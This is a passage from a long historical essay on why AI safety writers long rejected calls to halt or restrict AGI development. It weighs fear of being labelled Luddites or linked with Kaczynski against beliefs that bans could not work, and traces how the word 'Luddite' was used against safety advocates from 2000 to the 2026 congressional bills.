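He did think advanced AGI carried significant risks, but his remedy was to build simple AGI systems and learn from them. In a later paper, which Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, he and Joel Pitt argued for investing in AGI early, while tools and hardware were still primitive enough to keep progress slow. They also thought governments were unlikely to regulate something so vaguely defined, with such obvious economic benefits, at least until an "AGI Sputnik" showed everyone that AGI was possible.

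Goertzel was building AGI himself, so he had a personal interest in the conclusion. His case shows that a person can reject restriction because he thinks the risk is manageable, without any view on whether a ban would work or who else supports it.

### The writers who wanted restriction

A few writers from the same period did want to stop AGI. Anthony Berglas made the most drastic proposal in his essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*. He believed that computers as powerful as human brains would be possible very soon, so he wanted governments to end AGI research, outlaw the production of more powerful processors and destroy some of the existing ones. The Luddites were known for breaking machines, so this proposal was very easy for hostile readers to attack.

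Sotala and Yampolskiy did not take advantage of it. They gave Berglas two neutral sentences and a footnote, and reported that he had since changed his mind and no longer thought it possible to restrict hardware effectively or to prevent AGI in any other way. Like nearly everyone else, he gave infeasibility as his reason. He told them this privately, after publishing the most embarrassing version of his view under his own name, so he had little reason to invent an excuse to protect his reputation.

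"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" treats other supporters of restriction unevenly. It answers McKibben's historical examples one by one: Japan took up arms again and fought in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and Western countries gave up DDT and ozone-destroying chemicals when reasonable alternatives existed, whereas AGI probably has none. It mentions in passing a proposal by Weng and colleagues to ban AGI, either permanently or until society could resolve conflicts between human and robot values. It also reports the essayist Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in computing depends on a few expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. The survey never answers Branwen, although his argument was the best reply then available to the claim that bans cannot work. MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 rests on similar reasoning.

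Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not viable. They knew of no case in which people had given up a general, multi-use technology "for good", and saw no theoretical reason to expect it in future. Branwen had arguably just supplied such a reason. A lack of permanent bans is also not evidence against a temporary one.

Sotala and Yampolskiy were much friendlier to restriction in their section on regulation. They described Grant Wilson's proposal for a treaty under which states would regulate dangerous research, or even temporarily prohibit it, once a body of experts agreed that there was reasonable cause for concern. They also described a proposal by Yampolskiy and a colleague for review boards, like those that oversee medical experiments, which would examine AGI research and could respond with anything from supervision to a complete ban. They counted regulation among the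 most promising approaches for the medium term. If restriction includes limits and temporary bans, they supported it in principle, but they rejected the kind of permanent abandonment that people associated with Joy. MIRI published the paper, and Sotala worked there at the time.

### Luddites and Kaczynski in these texts

This table shows which reasons each text relies on. A dash means the reason plays no real part in the text. The table omits Goertzel's post because he mainly disputed the danger.

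| Text | Others will build it | Disarms the careful | Delay costs lives or benefits | AGI reduces other risks | Needs surveillance | Luddites, Kaczynski, technophobia or reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Luddites are everywhere!* (2000) | Only that the plan is unworkable | – | Yes | – | Yes | Clark brings up both Luddites and Kaczynski; the reply discusses neither |
| More (2000) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Neither; mocks hippies and calls the public unreasonably afraid |
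| Hughes (2001), as summarised by Sotala and Yampolskiy | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | None in the summary |
| Bostrom (2002) | Yes | Partly | Conditionally | Yes | – | Neither; a footnote on the effects of advocating a position |
| Hughes (2007) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for technology in general | – | Calls Joy's essay Luddite and describes a neo-Luddite movement |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | None in its discussion of strategy |
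| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Yes, with doubts | – | Conditionally | Yes | – | None in its discussion of futility |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) | Yes | As a reason to regulate | – | – | Yes | None in its section on relinquishment; does not cite Kaczynski |

In *Relinquishment or Regulation* (2001), Hughes argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. He also thought the renunciation of germ weapons was a poor precedent, since no country had given up peaceful biotechnology, and none should.

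In the later chapter Hughes called Joy's essay "a Luddite jeremiad" and said it had strengthened a growing neo-Luddite movement. But he agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and called for dramatic action through international regulation, with inspections and serious sanctions. His examples of weak enforcement, such as the United Nations' failure to stop the killing in Darfur, count against his own proposal nearly as much as against a ban. Hughes evidently thought the word "Luddite" was useful for discrediting a remedy, and he did not worry that sharing Joy's fears would make him a Luddite.

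None of the texts in the table cites Kaczynski as a source on relinquishment. Kurzweil had quoted him in his reply to Joy, but rejected his call to give up technology altogether. Sotala and Yampolskiy traced relinquishment from Samuel Butler, who urged "war to the death" against machines in 1863, directly to Joy. Brown and Duguid, who criticized Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), accepted that he was clearly no Luddite but accused technological prophets of tunnel vision.

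These absences are some evidence against the deterrence claim. If the association with Kaczynski had been a major consideration for these writers, one might expect at least one of them to have mentioned it as a drawback of supporting restriction. The evidence is weak, though, because a writer deterred by the association would have had good reason to keep quiet about it and give a better-sounding argument. Writers who argued against a ban also had no need to raise the subject, since they were in no danger of being mistaken for Luddites. Joy, who argued for a ban, did raise it. Anyone who considered writing in favour of restriction and decided against it left no such text to examine.

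The mailing list is another reason for caution about the published texts, which are an incomplete record of what people in these circles were thinking. Clark made the connection to Kaczynski at once among friends. Two months later More, writing for the same movement, left Kaczynski out of an essay meant for outsiders. He may have thought the comparison unimportant, unfair or undignified.

Two passages come closer to a concern about reputation. More complained that Joy was scaring "a public already unreasonably afraid" of genetic engineering and other technologies. More was worried about the reputation of technology, which could make a person reluctant to publicise even a danger he believed in. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that planning for nanotechnology becomes more complicated when one considers the "memetic consequences of advocating various positions at various times", meaning the effects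 a position has as it spreads from person to person. So he had at least considered that these effects might be a reason to advocate something later, or not at all. But he was writing about nanotechnology, and he did not indicate which positions he meant.

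## Did fear of being seen as anti-technology hold researchers back?

Before 2015, writers who opposed restriction rarely mentioned how supporting it might affect their reputations. In 2022, as some of their colleagues began to reconsider, a few people described a reluctance to support it that the published arguments did not seem to fully explain. There is little such testimony, but it is the most direct evidence for the claim that fear of being seen as anti-technology held researchers back.

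### What Grace reported

In December 2022 Katja Grace wrote that people worried about extinction from AI usually answered "of course not" to the idea of actively slowing it down, and then avoided the subject. She knew many of these people because she ran AI Impacts, a research project she described in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* as housed at MIRI but fairly separate from it. Their response puzzled her because some of them had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. They had tried harder when they met enormous technical difficulties in that work, yet they gave up on slowing AI down because of political difficulties.

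Grace listed ten arguments she had heard against slowing down, followed by eight motives she considered "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly". One was that people who appreciate what technology has done for humanity can find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". Another was that the idea of slowing AGI makes people think of sabotage or terrorism, rather than duller things such as lobbying laboratories to agree on when they would pause, and so they drop the thought as soon as they can. Grace also agreed with a pseudonymous writer called lc that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic, but she thought the taboo needed explaining.

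Most of the other motives have nothing to do with anti-technology radicals. Some people hoped AGI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, and some found building minds too interesting to oppose. Others disliked conflict, or assumed that a temporary delay was worthless. Grace did not rank these motives. She listed motives that had come up at least once in conversation or seemed to be at work. She called her view of the community "a one-person window" and doubted that the whole list fully explained the neglect.

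She was also writing in retrospect, about attitudes that had already begun to change, in an essay meant to change them further. That aim may have given her a reason to emphasize embarrassment, which is easier to answer than a good argument. I see no reason to doubt that she had met people who felt this way, but we can't tell from her account how many there were, or whether any of them would have supported restriction if they had felt differently. Her list of motives also doesn't mention Kaczynski.

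### Discomfort at siding with Luddites

A person who loves technology may dislike agreeing with Luddites even if nobody else finds out. This would likely bother people from extropian circles, where contempt for Luddites was part of the culture. Grace's remark about pain is the clearest evidence that anyone felt this discomfort.

Four days after Grace's essay, Barnett (2022) considered in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* whether people worried about extinction should help artists who wanted to restrict AI image generators. He was disappointed by what he called neo-Luddite sentiment, because he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be hugely valuable and that protecting artists' incomes did not justify giving it up. But he objected mainly to the policies. He argued that tighter copyright law would restrict the data developers could use, which might not slow the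 dangerous parts of AI development and might deprive alignment researchers of data they needed. The law might also be hard to replace with a better one later. He was sympathetic to many of Grace's arguments for delay, and he supported campaigning for regulation explicitly about extinction.

Barnett evidently disliked being on the same side as neo-Luddites but still judged the policy on its merits, or at least believed he did. David Manheim objected in a reply that the post encouraged "social condemnation" of anyone who cooperated with the other side. Barnett answered that he was not asking people to refuse to associate with neo-Luddites, and noted that he had put the word "slightly" back in the title. Another reader was happy to be called a Luddite in some senses of the word.

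Researchers also had a practical reason to be careful about allies. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an organiser for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, said there was a real risk of it becoming "simply" an anti-AI group, and estimated that about half of those who joined were much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. A researcher who worried about this could have been protecting his message rather than his self-image.

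### Fear of losing AI researchers as allies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected attempts to slow AGI through regulation to fail because practically everyone likes scientific progress and the jobs and cures it brings. He also expected them to do harm by making AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". This is the only testimony in which "Luddites" appears as a label safety researchers feared. The word comes fourth in a list of insults, and any of the others would have done the same damage. Byrnes worried about losing the cooperation of the people who would build AGI, and seems not to have cared much about the word itself.

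Scott Alexander made a similar argument at greater length in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a blog essay that Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as a recording that August. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and wrote that AI safety worked this way. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing most to advance AI. In Grace's summary, he objected that a slowdown would mainly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, that worldwide coordination would be very hard, and that campaigning against AI companies would betray friends whose goodwill made AI safer.

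None of these objections is about being taken for a Luddite. Alexander even cited the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as evidence that regulation can stop an industry. Many technology enthusiasts consider both policies disasters, so a writer worried about their opinion of him might have chosen other examples.

Grace replied that few AI researchers want to destroy the world and many take the risk seriously, so asking for caution means cooperating with them. She also disliked calling this "defecting." If people fear that AI companies might retaliate, she wrote, they should say so rather than imply that they would be behaving badly. She added that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning, since they had no friendships with AI researchers to lose.

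Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, had spent a decade organising in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the work on AI safety. She founded PauseAI US after an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she says she saw an approach that "wasn't being tried". She organised two protests in 2023, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*.

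In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore writes that pursuing the campaign forced her to quit her job at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and eventually to give up a community she loved. She thinks most effective altruists reject a pause because it would "compromise their reputation with and access to industry". In her account, technical work has the highest status and people want to impress industry insiders, so they avoid the simple statements that campaigning requires.

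Elmore's testimony is about a reputation for being sophisticated and useful to AI companies. She does not describe anyone as afraid of resembling a machine-breaker. She was also angry, and she asked for donations in the same post. One reader suggested that the explanation was ordinary disagreement about whether a movement would work, how much safety work people could do inside the companies, and how likely catastrophe was. Another noted that many of her posts had been well received on the movement's forum. Elmore answered that the forum's younger readers liked the idea of a pause but the professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area did not.

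Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, shared her view of the cause. Replying to a reader of his essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, he wrote that these subcultures had conditioned people to think they must "play nice" with the AI industry. He thought people outside them reacted more decisively to the risk of extinction.

### The association with violence

Of these mechanisms, only the association with violence has a link to Kaczynski. Apart from Grace's remark about terrorism, the best evidence for it is the reaction to an argument that lc published in April 2022. lc argued that people who considered AGI more dangerous than an Iranian bomb should try to get leading AI researchers to stop, just as Israel had tried to delay Iran's nuclear programme through sanctions, sabotage and efforts to persuade scientists to defect. lc's example of such an effort was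 a polite discussion of an hour or so with members of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that released language models, about the harm their publications might do.

One reader remarked that lc had apparently not read the Unabomber's manifesto but had reached some of its conclusions independently. Another asked people not to physically harm AI researchers in the way the Israelis were alleged to have harmed Iranian scientists. So twenty-two years after Joy's essay, a proposal to talk to people still reminded one reader of Kaczynski. But this was one remark in a long discussion, and most of those who replied were sympathetic to lc. The Israeli comparison, which lc had chosen, was also a closer example of violence than Kaczynski.

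In the same discussion, one participant reported feeling inhibited, in a way that was hard to put into words, when trying to think about the subject. Another denied that there was any taboo, having discussed the idea with various people for five years. This participant had argued against calling for bans, "at least not yet", because safety researchers needed to win over the industry, but had since changed their mind. AGI now seemed likely around 2030 rather than 2040, and it no longer seemed safe to assume that a ban would become easier as the danger grew more obvious. lc then conceded that "taboo" was the wrong word and that "weird resistance" was more accurate. Grace repeated "quasi-taboo" eight months later without mentioning the concession.

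Other writers found it easy to separate restriction from violence. Alexander did so in one sentence, pointing out that violent or illegal acts would be the quickest way to lose all support. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for "a law against further escalation of AGI capabilities", which is very different from a private bombing campaign. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the man accused of an attack had posted in PauseAI's public chat. This made the association harder to dismiss, but it cannot explain why anyone stayed silent before 2022.

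### Wei Dai's question

The computer scientist Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, later asked why the field had been so united. Dai wrote that for about twenty years almost everyone had wanted to build a safe superintelligence and had not bothered trying to coordinate a pause. Apart from Dai's own posts, the nearest exception Dai could find was a 2013 essay in which Brian Tomasik unenthusiastically recommended international cooperation. Dai asked whether anyone remembered others.

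One person cited Joy's essay and quoted its passage on relinquishment at length, without mentioning Kaczynski. Others pointed to an anonymous questioner who had raised the matter with Yudkowsky in 2021, and to a 2017 internal MIRI document. Nobody seems to have mentioned Anthony Berglas, who had wanted to destroy powerful processors, or the treaty proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy had surveyed. The field was therefore less unanimous than Dai remembered. Stigma might explain why these proposals were so easy to forget, but people also forget proposals they considered unworkable.

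The explanations that people offered were mostly about beliefs:

- They had not expected computing power to be a bottleneck, so enforcing a ban would have required much more intrusion than controlling a few chip factories.
- They had expected AI to improve so suddenly that there would be no period in which the public could talk to a clever machine, become alarmed and demand a halt.
- They had feared that drawing attention to AGI would encourage more people to build it.

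Dai objected that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher, held different beliefs on these points, and that his way of thinking spread through the 2010s as machine learning improved, yet no significant campaign for a pause appeared. Someone else replied that a pause makes sense only once there is a race to oppose. Dai thought researchers could at least have prepared by discussing politics, raising money, finding allies, and admitting in public that alignment research might fail.

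Nobody in this exchange said that fear of being seen as a Luddite had held researchers back, although Dai practically invited people to suggest hidden motives. This is slightly stronger evidence against that explanation than the silence of the earlier published texts, because by then restriction was respectable and nobody had much to lose by admitting to past embarrassment. Even so, people may prefer to remember their past positions as reasoned rather than as driven by embarrassment.

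### What the explanations predict

The explanations make different predictions about when support for restriction would grow, whether people would favour it more in private than in public, and whether they would look for milder names for it.

| Explanation | When support should grow | Private and public views | Milder names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort at siding with Luddites | When other technology enthusiasts back restriction | Similar, since people avoid the idea even in private | Welcome |
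| Fear of losing AI researchers as allies | When AI researchers back restriction, or relations with companies sour | More support in private | Welcome |
| Association with violence | When people can point to peaceful examples | Similar | Welcome |
| Belief that restriction cannot work | When public support or enforcement looks possible | People openly call it desirable but hopeless | Unnecessary |
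| Hope of solving alignment in time | When research disappoints or AGI looks closer | Similar | Unnecessary |

The events of 2022 are more informative about timing than those of 2023, because the movement towards restriction began before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. lc wrote in April and Alexander in August, and Grace had been arguing with people for months before her essay appeared. As far as I can tell, nothing had made Luddites more respectable that spring. But on 1 April Yudkowsky had announced, in a post that was only partly an April Fool's joke, that MIRI did not expect humanity to survive and would try to help it "die with dignity". Others had come to expect AGI sooner. This suggests that people first moved towards restriction more because they had lost hope than because they had become less embarrassed to be associated with Luddites.

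Support grew much faster in 2023, but by then the public had used ChatGPT, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and well-known AI researchers were calling for a pause. Every explanation in the table predicts growth under those conditions.

Some evidence suggests that people favoured restriction more in private than in public. In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt, wrote that they had met safety researchers, investors and politicians who said that stopping AGI would be wonderful but was infeasible. These people said they would therefore advocate a weaker policy, and that they would lose influence over it if they were known to hold an extreme view. Buteau and Bagiński, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, likewise write that many staff at AI companies who fear extinction would prefer a ban on AGI to the present course.

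Leahy and Gabe called this concealment lying, which annoyed several readers. One replied that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most people at these organisations held the private belief Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. The two campaigners name hardly anybody, so their claim is difficult to check. If they are right, this is the best evidence that concern for reputation changed what researchers said in public. But the people they describe started out believing that a halt was infeasible, and feared looking extreme and losing influence. Anyone proposing an unpopular policy, on technology or anything else, might fear the same.

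Some researchers were open about their fears. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, the introduction to an interview with Elmore, recounts that the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic and wrote publicly that the technology such companies were building had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore commented, "Sellout".

Proposals for restriction did reappear under milder names. Grace observed that people already gave serious thought to versions of it, such as differential progress or an agreement to slow down at some later point, while "wincing" at the idea stated plainly. She added that this diagnosis might be unfair, and it partly is. Bostrom had argued for differential progress on its merits in 2002, and someone who thinks it better than a general slowdown is not using a euphemism. The "responsible scaling policies" of 2023 are closer to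 one. Under these, a company promises to hold back if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle, which amounts to a conditional pause that the company administers itself. Leahy and Gabe complained that proponents had presented these policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. But companies have a commercial reason to prefer that arrangement, so the milder name is little evidence that anyone feared being called a Luddite.

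The word "progress" was still causing problems years later. In *We can prevent progress*, Grace objected that people who call a slowdown impossible also imply that wanting one is backward, because "progress" ordinarily means that things are getting better. One of her critics avoided the word and thought a halt unlikely because there was no scientific consensus on the danger, the economic costs would be huge, and countries would have to act together quickly. Max More or Hughes would have recognised these reasons.

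### How far the fear of a race explains the reluctance

Grace suspected that people had not thought carefully about the most common strategic objection, that rivals would win if careful developers slowed down. In her model of an ordinary arms race, a side loses one unit by building a weapon, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each side therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

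She then supposed that any building brings a 50 per cent chance of doom, which lowers everyone's payoff by 10 on average. A side that builds alone gets 9 if the world survives and −11 if it does not, an average of −1, which is less than the 0 it would get if neither side built. If the other side is building anyway, a side gets −6 on average by joining in and −10 by abstaining. Each side should therefore copy the other, so two sides that trust each other can both stop.

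With these payoffs, building is always best if the chance of doom is below 45 per cent and never best if it is above 90 per cent. Grace admitted that she had made the numbers up, and real stakes would be very different, but the general pattern is plausible. Someone who put the risk at ten per cent could oppose a slowdown because of rivals, with no hidden motive. For someone who thought catastrophe nearly certain, a race would be no reason to build AGI. Yudkowsky thought this by 2021 and still did not call for restriction, so he must have had another reason.

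### Yudkowsky and MIRI after 2021

In November 2021, Yudkowsky told an anonymous questioner that the main obstacle to restricting AGI was technical. Even several major governments acting together could not stop somebody else from building it within a couple of years, he said, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry, except for a single hidden base, but that "Earth was never going to go down that route".

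This exchange counts against the idea that discomfort about Luddism was stopping him. He had imagined a far more drastic restriction than Joy proposed and described the society that adopted it as better coordinated than ours, but he did not believe that real governments would do it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the open letter that McKibben backed and that prompted Elmore's campaign. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories refused the six-month pause, but they took care not to sound hostile to technology. They said they did not want to pause AI development in general, and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people enjoyed the systems they already had. Like Joy, they evidently expected to be accused of Luddism and spoke out anyway.

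Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* a week later, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war. He had named this same condition in 2021, so his opinion of what a ban would require had hardly changed, but he was now prepared to ask for one. He mentioned one reason in the essay. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might kill everyone, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it, and this had given him a little hope.

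The same reaction may also have made him less afraid of ridicule, but he had not shown much fear of it before. He had recommended in a national magazine that governments use air strikes to enforce a treaty, which someone worried about seeming violent would be unlikely to do.

MIRI followed him in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought researchers very unlikely to solve alignment in time. That spring it said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and led the *AI 2027* forecast, now also favours a slowdown, which the United States and China would agree on and verify. His plan is hard to call Luddite because, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks the world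 economy might still double every year under it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for an international ban to a general audience. They presented themselves as people who like technology but make an exception for superintelligence, because nobody gets a second attempt if it goes wrong. They also suggested that, during a halt, scientists might look for ways to make people more intelligent, so that someone might eventually be smart enough to solve alignment. McKibben has opposed that kind of enhancement since 2003, and Kaczynski would have strongly opposed it too.

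## The word Luddite as a reply to warnings about AI

Joy, who proposed giving up some technologies, expected people to call him a Luddite. Fifteen years later, a group of people received a prize for Luddism even though they had mostly asked for safety research.

### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology idea. In December 2015 it published a shortlist of ten and invited the public to vote. ITIF (2015) wrote that neo-Luddites had given up sledgehammers for "bad ideas" and wanted a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change".

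The nominees had little in common. They included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against "killer robots", the paper industry (for opposing electronic labels), states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, and governments that protected taxi drivers from competition. Some were businesses protecting their income, and others probably cared about privacy. One of the extropians who attacked Joy in 2000 complained that Joy had ignored the dangers of universal monitoring. ITIF would have counted that extropian as a neo-Luddite too if he had objected to licence-plate readers.

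The AI alarmists won with 27 per cent of the vote. In its January 2016 announcement, ITIF (2016) named Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among them. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite, but complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse. He thought that talk of doom, such as Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", would frighten policymakers and the public into supporting less AI research, which would mean fewer jobs and lower wages. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the awards "dumb" and pointed out that the previous year's winners were the states that stopped Tesla, Musk's own company, from selling its cars directly to customers.

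The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had replied on Christmas Eve with *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), which described what the researchers wanted. Thousands had signed two open letters, one supporting research to keep AI beneficial and the other opposing offensive autonomous weapons. Musk had given $10 million for the research. Russell and Tegmark wrote that their goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue.

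The signatories of the weapons letter did ask for a restriction, but it was a narrow one of the kind Kurzweil favoured. ITIF had nominated the campaign against such weapons separately. Musk had also said in 2014 that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI. But neither he nor the signatories of the research letter had asked anyone to stop working on AGI.

Russell and Tegmark argued that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. This answers the insult but doesn't show that the warning is correct, since a great engineer can be wrong about a danger. They had a better answer to Atkinson's prediction about funding, which was that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate intensified, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, partly from Musk. Investment has grown enormously since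 then. Public alarm may have discouraged some investors, but it also led some people who shared it to start AI companies.

### Russell's comparison with nuclear engineers

Russell returned to the accusation in 2019 in answer to Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had compared fears about AI with those of weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell wrote that this was like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they point out that a fission reaction needs to be controlled. A reactor is useful only because engineers control the reaction, so the people who work on control are helping to build it. Russell thought the same was true of AI, which would bring no benefits if nobody dealt with the risks.

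Russell's comparison with nuclear power is a good defence of safety research, but it doesn't help someone who wants a ban. A person who says nobody should build a reactor until we know how to control the reaction is opposing nuclear power for the time being. That person isn't necessarily a Luddite, but needs a different defence, such as Grace's point that someone can love technology and still reject a particular product. Russell's reply may even have made restriction look worse, because it cleared safety researchers of Luddism by distinguishing them from people who want to stop AI development.

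Russell suspected that AI researchers denied the danger mainly out of "tribalism", treating any mention of risk as an attack on their field.

### Insults collected by Yampolskiy

Critics of AI safety used many insults besides "Luddite". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists several dozen from the published debate. Some, such as "luddite", "technophobic" and "technopanic", accuse people of hostility to machines, but most accuse them of foolishness or fantasy, such as "paranoid", "crypto-religious", "alchemists" and "AI weenies". The same is true of most of the names that Steven Byrnes feared AI researchers would use.

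Yampolskiy's survey includes the objection "Keep it Quiet", the view that public discussion of AI risk could jeopardise research funding, bring on regulation and damage the field's reputation. He reports that an earlier paper, on AI deliberately designed to be malevolent, drew messages from senior researchers who feared its effect on funding. The survey also lists the excuse "I don't want to make important AI researchers angry at me". This pressure discouraged any description of the danger, whether or not it led to a call for restriction.

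Yampolskiy also insulted some opponents, calling them "AI risk deniers" by analogy with climate change deniers. He repeated another researcher's suggestion that spreading misinformation about superintelligence should damage a person's reputation. Anyone who thinks "Luddite" is unfair because it replaces an argument with a label should be uneasy about "denier" too.

### Andreessen and Thiel

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, used the word more broadly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that markets and technology had raised living standards for centuries despite "continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He listed "existential risk" first among the names for what he considered a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, ahead of "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He also wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that it was "a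 form of murder" to allow deaths that AI would have averted if its development had not been prevented.

Andreessen ended with a list of "patron saints" that includes Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly. Both had agreed in print with part of Kaczynski's manifesto, but neither seems to have lost any standing with Andreessen, presumably because both wanted more technology.

By this time some people who warned about AGI did want to stop it. A February 2024 feature in *The Guardian* counted Yudkowsky, who had once scorned Luddites, among "neo-luddites".

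The investor Peter Thiel went further in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. He said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). This is false of Yudkowsky, who wants to halt only one technology. Thiel should have known better, because he had funded Yudkowsky's research for years, as WhoWhatWhy's *Peter Thiel, Antichrist, The Devil, Greta Thunberg* points out.

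The insult has an argument behind it. *EA as Antichrist*, which summarises Peter Thiel's view without endorsing or criticising it, explains that he expects the Antichrist to promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state, and that he considers AI the only promising way to avoid stagnation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes a later essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe. In Thiel's account, AI safety researchers are naive rather than wicked, and the treaties and moratoriums they ask for would give a future tyrant the institutions he needs.

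Without the theology, this is a familiar worry that Bostrom and MIRI's treaty drafters have raised themselves. Anyone proposing a worldwide halt should explain what would limit the enforcers' powers. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg is more persuasive when he says that calling regulators the Antichrist's helpers prevents any discussion of whether a particular rule is a good one.

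### The 2026 bills

The word was less prominent in the fight over the AI bills of 2026 than one might expect. The clearest example comes from Sen. Bernie Sanders, who was its target. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from his office, quotes a February 2026 statement in which he recalled that people had seen his proposed moratorium as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea" and added, "Well, not any more." He names no critic in the quotation, so it shows how he thought people saw his proposal rather than what any particular opponent said.

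If opponents did call the moratorium Luddite, the label had some basis. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reports that the pause would last until national safeguards protected workers, consumers and the environment. A bill that stops construction partly to protect workers is closer to the Luddites' own complaints than one meant to prevent human extinction.

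The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed in September was harder to dismiss as the work of people who hate technology. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems. A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. A week earlier, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) had reported that the industry was issuing increasingly urgent warnings. The executives wanted more government oversight, far short of a ban, but their warnings made it awkward to claim that only technophobes fear AI.

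Some sceptics accused people who warn about AI of promoting the industry, which is nearly the opposite of the Luddite charge that they are its enemies. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Republicans in Congress dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab, trusting the technology but not the companies.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected to the drafting of the Sanders–Casar bill, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use had the traits it would ban. In 2003 the magazine had called McKibben a technophobe. The drafting objection is more useful than that label because anyone can check it against the bill's text and the sponsors can change the wording.

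### Labelled without asking for a halt

The following table compares what the targets wanted when critics called them Luddites or grouped them with Luddites.

| Who used the word | Target | What the target had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 2015–16 | Musk, Hawking and others | Safety research; a ban on some weapons; in Musk's case, perhaps some oversight |
| Etzioni, as answered by Russell | Musk and Hawking | Recognition of the danger |
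| Andreessen, 2023 | People who speak of existential risk | Anything from research to a worldwide halt |
| *The Guardian*, 2024 | Yudkowsky | A worldwide end to large training runs |
| Thiel, 2025 | Yudkowsky and Thunberg | The same worldwide end; action on climate change |
| Unnamed critics, as reported by Sanders | Sanders | A pause on new data centres |

The first two rows fit poorly with the deterrence claim, because critics used the word even against people who had not asked for a halt. By January 2016, anyone in the field could have seen this and concluded that keeping quiet about restriction offered little protection. If fear of the word had been the main obstacle, more researchers might have begun to support restriction openly that year, but such support remained rare until 2022.

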